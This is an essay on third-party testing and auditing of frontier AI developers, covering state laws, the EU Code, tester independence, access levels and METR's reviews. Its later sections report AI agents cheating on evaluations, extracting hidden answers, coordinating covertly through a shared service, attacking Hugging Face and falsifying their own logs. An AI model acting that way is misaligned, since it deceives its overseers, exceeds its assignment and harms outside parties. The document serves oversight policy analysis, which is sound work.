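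In 2026, Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, which Anthropic and OpenAI both unexpectedly endorsed, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that OpenAI also backed the shared approach of the three state laws as a basis for a national standard. Large companies that already pay outside testers lose little from a yearly audit, and they gain something if their rivals have to pay for one too. This may partly explain their support, though it doesn't make that support insincere.

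The trade groups NetChoice and CTA opposed the audit clause. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice that the clause created "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". CTA wrote that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow.

The fullest version of the argument is in CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter to Governor JB Pritzker. CCIA wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits, meaning that auditors had no recognised certificates, licences or supervisory bodies. It warned that companies would go through "process for process's sake" and that auditors would reach inconsistent results. CCIA wanted Illinois to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether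 independent verification was feasible, including whether objective measures exist and whether a state agency could license the verifiers.

CCIA was largely right about the facts, but its proposed remedy, a study, is less convincing. Few people will train for a profession that has no customers, and a study does not create any. Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied to critics that the audit duty starts only in 2028, which leaves time to prepare, and that checking a company against its own framework is a fairly modest task. The second point also counts against the law because, as the Center acknowledged, an auditor can do very little with a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

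A New York bill from May 2026 handles the shortage better. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced by the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, would require large developers to hire a verifier every year. Until 2029, they could choose anyone without a financial stake in the company. Meanwhile, a state office would write rules for accrediting verifiers, and from 2029 developers would have to choose an accredited one. The bill would create demand for verifiers first and set a quality standard soon after. The first reports might be poor, but regulators would learn from them what the standard should contain.

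In Congress, two House members also released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would require audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Government institutes, voluntary tests and testing after release

Legislators who don't want to make private outside tests compulsory have three main alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | When does the test happen? | Can the company avoid it? |
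|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test under the Code | The company | Before release | Yes, through an exception or by not signing |
| Government institute | The government | Before or after release | Yes before release, where access is voluntary |
| Voluntary private test | The company | Usually before release | Yes |
| Open testing after release | Anyone who is interested | After release | Hardly, if the public can use the model |

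Government institutes are the best placed of these to test models for weapons risks. Their staff can hold security clearances, and the institutes don't depend on the companies for income. One institute can also run the same test on every company's models. Britain's AISI has shown that a government can hire the necessary people. In the statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter credited AISI's success to active headhunting, unusually high pay and fast recruitment. They urged the Commission to do the same and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

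As the chairs also noted, AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on a company's goodwill for access before a release. An institute that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model. Politics also complicates testing by CAISI, which belongs to the US Department of Commerce. In June 2026 the department withdrew export controls affecting Anthropic but reserved the right to reconsider. A company in that position might hesitate to show its unreleased models to another part of the same department. Foreign governments may also be reluctant to rely on CAISI's results.

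Voluntary testing has produced nearly all of the evidence so far, and it lets companies and testers try new methods without waiting for a rule. But it works least well for the companies that most need testing, because a developer that expects a bad result can choose an easier test, a friendlier tester or no tester, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

Open testing after release is cheap, involves far more people than any company could hire, and examines the product people use. But outsiders normally see only the public version, whose safeguards can hide what a thief could do with the weights. Their testing also begins only after release, when the model can already cause harm. Outside testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights.

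The evidence supports compulsory outside testing only for models that go beyond anything outsiders have already examined, with government institutes running the weapons tests where they have the staff. There are too few good testers to extend the requirement to every model above 10²⁵ operations, and most of those models will soon be ordinary. The AI Office could use the "similarly safe or safer" exception to separate the models that need outside testing from those that don't fairly well, if it required the chain of comparisons to start with a model that outsiders had actually tested.

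## Appointing outside experts and giving them access

A company that has agreed to outside testing still has to choose the testers, pay them, sign a contract, give them access to the model and agree on what they may publish. It can weaken the test at each of these steps, sometimes without meaning to.

### Who is qualified and who is independent

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires an outside evaluator to have significant expertise in the risk and experience testing models, to have proper information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them. The company must explain its choice in the Model Report.

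The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code adds that an "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The Code doesn't say how much money or help amounts to dependence, and most testers get something from the companies they test.

Under EU rules for the auditors of listed companies, an audit firm must disclose when one client has supplied more than 15% of its fees for three consecutive years. A testing organisation with an income of €2 million would reach 15% with a single €300,000 contract, the hypothetical price used earlier for testing one risk. A strict 15% limit would therefore exclude many small specialists, which compulsory disclosure at that level would not do.

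Free computing is harder to classify. METR is funded by donations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The value of this support can be considerable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in one set of hacking tests by AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Sixty runs at the higher budget would use 6 billion tokens, which would cost between $30,000 and $150,000 at the prices Artificial Analysis (2026) gave for Claude Opus 4.6 ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens).

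A tester that had to buy tokens for its tests would run fewer or shorter ones, so free tokens for the test itself are harmless. Credits for the tester's other research are closer to a gift, and the company can stop giving them after a bad report.

Individual testers can also have conflicts of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that testers who used to work for an AI company may still own shares that they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job there. Anyone with shares in a company should not test its models. Future jobs are harder to restrict, because AI companies are the main employers in the field and a long ban on joining them would discourage good people from becoming testers. A fair compromise seems to be a one-year wait before whoever led the test can join the company, with disclosure for the rest of the team.

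### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on paying for outside checks comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

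But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

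- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

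The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of those plants without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

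Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives, rather than the firms' qualifications, made the difference.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Re-checks are weak if auditors still gain business from a reputation for leniency, and random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

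### A market with few buyers and few testers

Gujarat had qualification rules, limits on how long a company could keep the same auditor, and a penalty for false reports, but more than a quarter of the readings were still false. The Code has qualification rules but no limit on how long a company can keep the same tester. On this evidence, tightening the qualification rules alone would do little.

Paying testers from a central pool would be easy to adopt for foundation models, but random assignment would be harder. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment, while perhaps three teams could test a frontier model for biological risks. Each team would know that it would deal with the same few companies repeatedly, whoever assigned the work.

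Access is a bigger problem for AI testers than money. An auditor inside a factory can measure its chimney emissions, but an AI tester needs the company to provide an unreleased model, often in a special version. METR depends on companies for this even though its funding comes from donations. A fund that paid testers but let each company decide which ones to admit would therefore leave the access problem unsolved.

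Re-checks would need some adapting for AI models. Two careful teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but if a second team gets a higher score from a model, the first team may have been lenient or the second may have had better tools. Either way, the regulator would learn that the low score was unreliable. Re-checking 20% of the 120 yearly tests in the earlier estimate would add 24 tests, enough work for two or three more teams. Paying testers for agreeing with the re-check would be unwise, because it would discourage them from trying unusual methods.

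According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or computing credits, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. This rule is necessary, but a tester who hopes for another contract can still guess which findings OpenAI would not welcome.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. A company spending $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would contribute about $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with the same company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

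Like the Gujarat system, the fund would pay assessors centrally and have someone other than the company choose them, but it would not include that system's random re-checks. Contributions would also be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessor could stop contributing. A compulsory fee would be safer but would probably need new legislation. Until then, the fund could at least require every contributor to admit whichever assessor the fund chose.

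### What the contract has to protect

Providers and outside experts both have confidential information, and a leak about an unreleased model could help a competitor or a criminal. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing and when, and they refer to it by a code name. The Code also calls for background checks on outsiders who might get access to unreleased weights.

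Testers need to keep their questions and methods secret from the company, which could otherwise train its next model to pass their tests. Appendix 3.5 therefore bars the company from storing or analysing testers' inputs and the model's outputs unless the testers agree. OpenAI says it has offered testing without data retention where necessary.

A good contract would also identify the exact model version being tested, set the computing budget, and require the company to report any changes it makes to the model during the test.

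### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each combining access to the model, time, and information about the model.

At level 1, testers send the model requests and read its answers. They can also use a version without refusal training, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters. The company gives them its standing instructions to the model, a description of its safeguards and an outline of the training data. They have at least 20 business days.

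At level 2, testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. The company describes its own test methods in detail.

At Level 3, testers can see and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can also see its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. They get full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and more than 20 business days for testing.

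| Level | False reassurance it helps to prevent | What testers can still miss | Security it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: requests and answers | A low score caused by refusals or filters, or by underperformance that is visible in the written reasoning | Abilities that requests alone don't bring out; hidden triggers for bad behaviour | Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts on the company's servers, safe storage of dangerous answers |
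| 2: fine-tuning and probabilities | A low score caused by weak prompting or small samples; abilities that appear after fine-tuning | Behaviour that leaves traces only inside the model | The same, plus protection for attack methods and for design details that the probabilities can reveal |
| 3: model internals | Underperformance or deception that doesn't show in any text | Anything that present tools can't interpret | Work on the company's premises or through a tightly controlled connection, with staff checks and a record of every action |

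Log-probabilities are useful for finding rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, testers who collect 60 answers have a 94% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94). With log-probabilities, they can read the 0.1% from a single request. Log-probabilities help much less with a hacking task that takes thousands of steps.

Extra information can also prevent false alarms. A tester who knows what was in the training data can better judge whether a high score reflects a real ability or a leaked answer. More time also helps, because testers can try to reproduce a surprising result before they report it.

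Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 the minimum under the Code and level 2 the current state of the art. They suggest level 1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, but many of those would qualify as "similarly safe or safer" and need no outside test. When an outside test is required, the testers must meet the same elicitation standard as the company's own staff, which may require fine-tuning. Level 2 therefore seems the better default for a new frontier model.

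Level 3 is more experimental, and outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026. It also carries the largest risk, because someone with enough access to the model's internals might be able to reconstruct parts of it. Running the tools on the company's own servers reduces that risk because the weights never leave those servers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that testers should get only the minimum information necessary. This is sensible security practice, but the company usually decides what is necessary before the tester has found anything. That decision would be easier to challenge if there were a default list of what testers can access for each risk, and the company gave written reasons for anything it withheld.

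### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside testers have wanted more access since at least GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, as saying that it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to make a reliable judgement.

Two years later, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, and said that testing abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

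Access improved that August. For GPT-5, METR could examine the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist meant to show whether the results might be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An automated review of the reasoning caught many cases of cheating and suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final version, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without safeguards) and to the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied a setup guide for outside testers and answered a questionnaire about risk. This is much better than the access given for o3, but still close to level 1. METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include fine-tuning or log-probabilities.

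The result was still inconclusive. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cases:

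| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. The access was useful because seeing how the model worked probably made the cheating easier to identify. But the test also needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, which more access would not have provided.

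Some tests take more computing power or engineering than outsiders have. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a criminal could make them. It then asked outside experts to review the method over several weeks rather than repeat the work, and changed the final process in response to their feedback. A reviewer can spot a badly designed test, but may miss a bug in software that only the company has run. Under the Code, such a review could supplement an outside test but not replace it, because Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders to conduct evaluations themselves.

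METR also wanted to know whether future models might learn to avoid detection. It said a normal test before release could not establish this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, closer to what an employee has.

### Who decides what the public can read

The Code's clearest protections apply after release. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must also publish suitable criteria for choosing among applicants. It does not have to provide this access for a risk on which the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

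The company must not retaliate against these researchers, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. Suing them or closing their accounts would presumably count as retaliation. To keep this protection, researchers must not deliberately:

- disrupt the service without permission;
- access or use confidential user data unlawfully;
- endanger public safety or security;
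- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure normally can't delay publication more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception makes sense for an unrepaired jailbreak that helps people make weapons, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that merely embarrasses the company.

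Measure 3.5 does not set the same time limit for experts who test the model before release. What they can publish, and when, depends mostly on their contracts. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers need the company's written approval before publishing, and information about unreleased models, including their outputs, is confidential. A version without safeguards is not normally released, so its test results could stay confidential long after the version with safeguards launches, even though they are the best evidence of what someone who stole the model could do with it. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets.

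OpenAI seems to have used these rights sparingly. Sato, of METR, listed what was missing from the public report on GPT-5: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

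A right of veto is also hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of independence, which requires that evaluators reach their conclusions free from the company's control. OpenAI could reply that it controls only what testers publish, not what they conclude. The Code partly supports that reply, because it says evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A better contract would let the company remove specific secrets within, say, ten business days, but not change or block a conclusion. The tester could then state publicly that something was missing.

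Legal protection for testers is patchier outside the Code. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that experts at an October 2024 workshop called for "safe harbours", legal guarantees for people who test AI in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law of security research, said existing protections for security testing needed to cover problems such as bias and harmful outputs too. The Code provides some of this protection, but it is voluntary, and it is unclear whether a researcher could enforce it in court. It also does little to protect testers whom a company quietly declines to hire again.

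### The timetable and the release schedule

The public call and the test alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The table, which is for a launch on Monday 4 October 2027, also includes rough guesses of 15 business days for the contract stage and ten for the report.

| Step | Business days | Dates in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public call | 20 | 5 July to 30 July |
| Selection, security checks and contract | 15 | 2 August to 20 August |
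| Testing and analysis | 20 | 23 August to 17 September |
| Report, corrections and release decision | 10 | 20 September to 1 October |

The total is 65 business days, or 13 weeks, and it assumes that the testers find nothing that takes long to fix.

Companies now release models faster than that. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's report on the next model, Opus 5.5, to 22 September. The gap is 60 days, or 42 business days. To finish the full process by 22 September, Anthropic would have had to open the call for Opus 5.5 on 23 June, a month before Opus 5 came out.

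The limit of 30 business days on delaying publication also looks long compared with this schedule. If a researcher had started testing Opus 5 on 24 July, reported a flaw after 20 business days and then waited the full 30 to publish, the finding would have appeared on 2 October. By then a newer model would have been out, though it might well have had the same flaw.

Appointing testers for a year at a time would solve much of the problem. The call, security checks and contract would happen once, and each new model would need only 20 business days for testing and ten for the report. Those 30 days would have fitted between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 with 12 to spare. But a tester with a standing contract has more to lose by upsetting the company, so it becomes more important that someone other than the company chooses and pays the testers.

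## Auditing the company as well as the model

Good testers with a year-long appointment would learn a lot about a company's models but very little about the company itself. Testing a model can't show whether staff left a filter switched off, whether anyone reads the warnings about the company's own AI agents, or whether the managers who approved a launch had seen the test results.

Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The company has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 unfiltered chats a day. A tester who attacked the filters throughout those eleven months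 could have found that they worked very well and still missed the failure, because the problem was which conversations they ran on.

An auditor with little technical skill could have caught this by drawing conversations at random and checking whether the filter had run on each, though not by reading the written policy alone. If contractor chats made up 1% of the total (an invented share), a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

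A company can do such checks itself through internal audit, a team that examines other departments' work and reports to the board rather than to those departments' managers. The assurance role in Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice is similar. Internal auditors know the systems and add little risk of a leak. But senior managers usually influence the auditors' budget and careers, and the auditors may share their colleagues' assumptions about what needs checking.

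Preparing for an outside review can help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August, while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

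### Compliance, adequacy and embedded assessment

Suppose a company promises in its framework that a person will review every alert about its internal AI agents within 24 hours. A compliance auditor would check whether a sample of alerts were reviewed on time. An adequacy auditor would ask whether 24 hours is fast enough, given that an agent might finish an attack in two hours. Assessors embedded in the company could test whether an agent can get past the monitor without triggering an alert.

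| Type of check | Main question | Evidence it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its framework or the law requires? | Records, samples of logs, interviews | Danger that the promises don't cover |
| Adequacy audit | Would the company's measures and reasoning keep the risk acceptable? | Full risk reports, test results, technical judgement | Daily practice that differs from the documents |
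| Embedded assessment | How do the safeguards work inside the company? | Access to systems, staff and documents like an employee's | Whatever the company puts out of bounds |

A compliance audit is the easiest kind to require by law, because two competent auditors should usually reach the same answer. Experts could easily disagree about adequacy, and a company could fairly complain if a penalty depended on which expert it got.

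### The Illinois audit

Section 10(d) of Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Developers below the law's revenue threshold have no such duty.

Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a safety framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the framework meets the statute's requirements and whether the company follows it. For example, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The auditor can check that this description exists and is true, so a developer that truthfully described a policy of rarely using outsiders would apparently pass.

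The duty starts on 1 January 2028, so the first audit reports may not appear until late that year. Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. Claude Opus 5.5 came two months after Opus 5, and at that pace a company would release about six models between audits.

How much an Illinois auditor finds will depend on access to the company's records and staff. To confirm that a company ran its promised tests before a launch, the auditor needs the dated test logs, the record of who approved the release, and a chance to question the testers without their managers present. If the company selects the files, it can leave out the unfavorable ones. The audit clause that New York dropped in June 2025 covered both access and publication, and it would be a sensible model for Illinois. The auditor's published report should at least list the promises checked and the records not seen.

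### Full compliance with a weak framework

In the first Illinois audit, the auditor would probably pass a developer that promised "appropriate monitoring" of its internal agents and monitored half of their sessions. But the auditor would have to report a breach at a developer that promised to monitor 99% of sessions and monitored 97%, even though that developer watches its agents far more closely.

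Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that this framework contained nothing binding on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the framework and changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility. That defence has some merit, because a company that faces penalties for every ambition it publishes will soon publish fewer. But an auditor who checks only the compliance framework may never read the more demanding policy.

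The state could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for a framework, such as a figure for how much internal activity the company monitors. It could also ask the auditor for a separate opinion on adequacy that carries no penalty. The easiest remedy would be for each published audit to list the promises that were too vague to check. A company with thirty such promises would face pressure to explain them, and the auditor wouldn't need to decide what good monitoring looks like.

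### How much confidence an audit can give

An "audit" can be anything from a week spent reading policies to months with full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can vouch mainly for the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2, which they see as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risk across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible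 yet, technically or organisationally.

The Illinois duty is hard to place on this scale. It covers whether the whole organisation follows its framework, which fits AAL-2, but an auditor could judge this from documents the company supplied, which is closer to AAL-1. In the contractor chats case, an auditor who accepted a written assurance that the filters covered all traffic would have missed the gap. An auditor working at AAL-2 should have asked for the traffic logs. If Illinois required every audit report to state its level, readers could tell a clean report by an auditor who had seen the logs from one by an auditor who had not.

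*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, a March opinion on how well a company contains its agents should lapse in May if the company gives those agents new permissions that month. The paper recommends periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated checks on whatever changes daily. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also know from experience what access assessors lack.

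### What happened when Europe audited online platforms

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its rules are more detailed than the Illinois clause. The platform pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. Auditors have a right to access relevant data and premises. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish this report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential passages from the public versions but not from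 the regulators' copies.

Large accounting firms wrote most of the first reports, which appeared in late 2024. Several big platforms received a negative overall opinion, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a clean result. But under the detailed audit rules, failing one duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform can receive the same overall opinion for a late report as for a serious failure to deal with risks to children.

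Critics of the first round said that auditors used different methods, which made platforms hard to compare, and examined procedures more closely than the quality of the platforms' risk assessments. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the duties readers cared about most. The rules also require each platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor with few alternatives may adopt those benchmarks, and the audit then has the same weakness as a check against a company's own framework.

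The European experience supports copying the rules on access, publication and replies to recommendations. It also suggests that Illinois should publish an audit method before audits begin, or each firm will invent its own.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public examples of an adequacy audit. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from very low in February to low in its August 2026 Risk Report. On 20 October, METR published its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

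Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the confidential version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

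The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. A risk that is low because the safeguards work may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models are weak, every release weakens the reassurance. The report covered the period to 15 July. By the time the review came out 97 days later, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check whether the monitors worked as described. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

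A second set of reviews covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of the risk as very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

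METR had much better access for this work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, from 12 August to 29 October, METR was given benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

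Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their subjective estimate was that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic's tier for automated research also requires a doubled pace and a judgement that automation caused much of it, so the company was at least close to its own limit. A compliance auditor who checked that Anthropic had compared its progress with the tier would have been satisfied, but METR's work showed how close the result was.

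Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. That right is useful and Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's word. A regulator could read the full version without exposing it to competitors.

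### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately. A flaw in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service.

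About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. At first, many worked together on their tasks. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to deceive the program that scored the agents. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and about 700 took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

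Many of them could already produce the secret codes that proved success, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. This finding is especially important for auditors because a compliance audit of a company's AI agents depends on logs. An auditor would need some logs that the agents could not access.

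OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back for two more visits after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days on site. The reviewers received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Reading all the transcripts in six days would have meant about 72 very long transcripts per person per day, so the reviewers gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues note that the reviewers could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly.

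OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore got a detailed account of the agents' actions but very little outside scrutiny of the company. Anyone judging OpenAI's controls would want to know who saw the warnings, when, and why the agents had days to organise.

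OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. METR also says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, although it stands by its conclusions.

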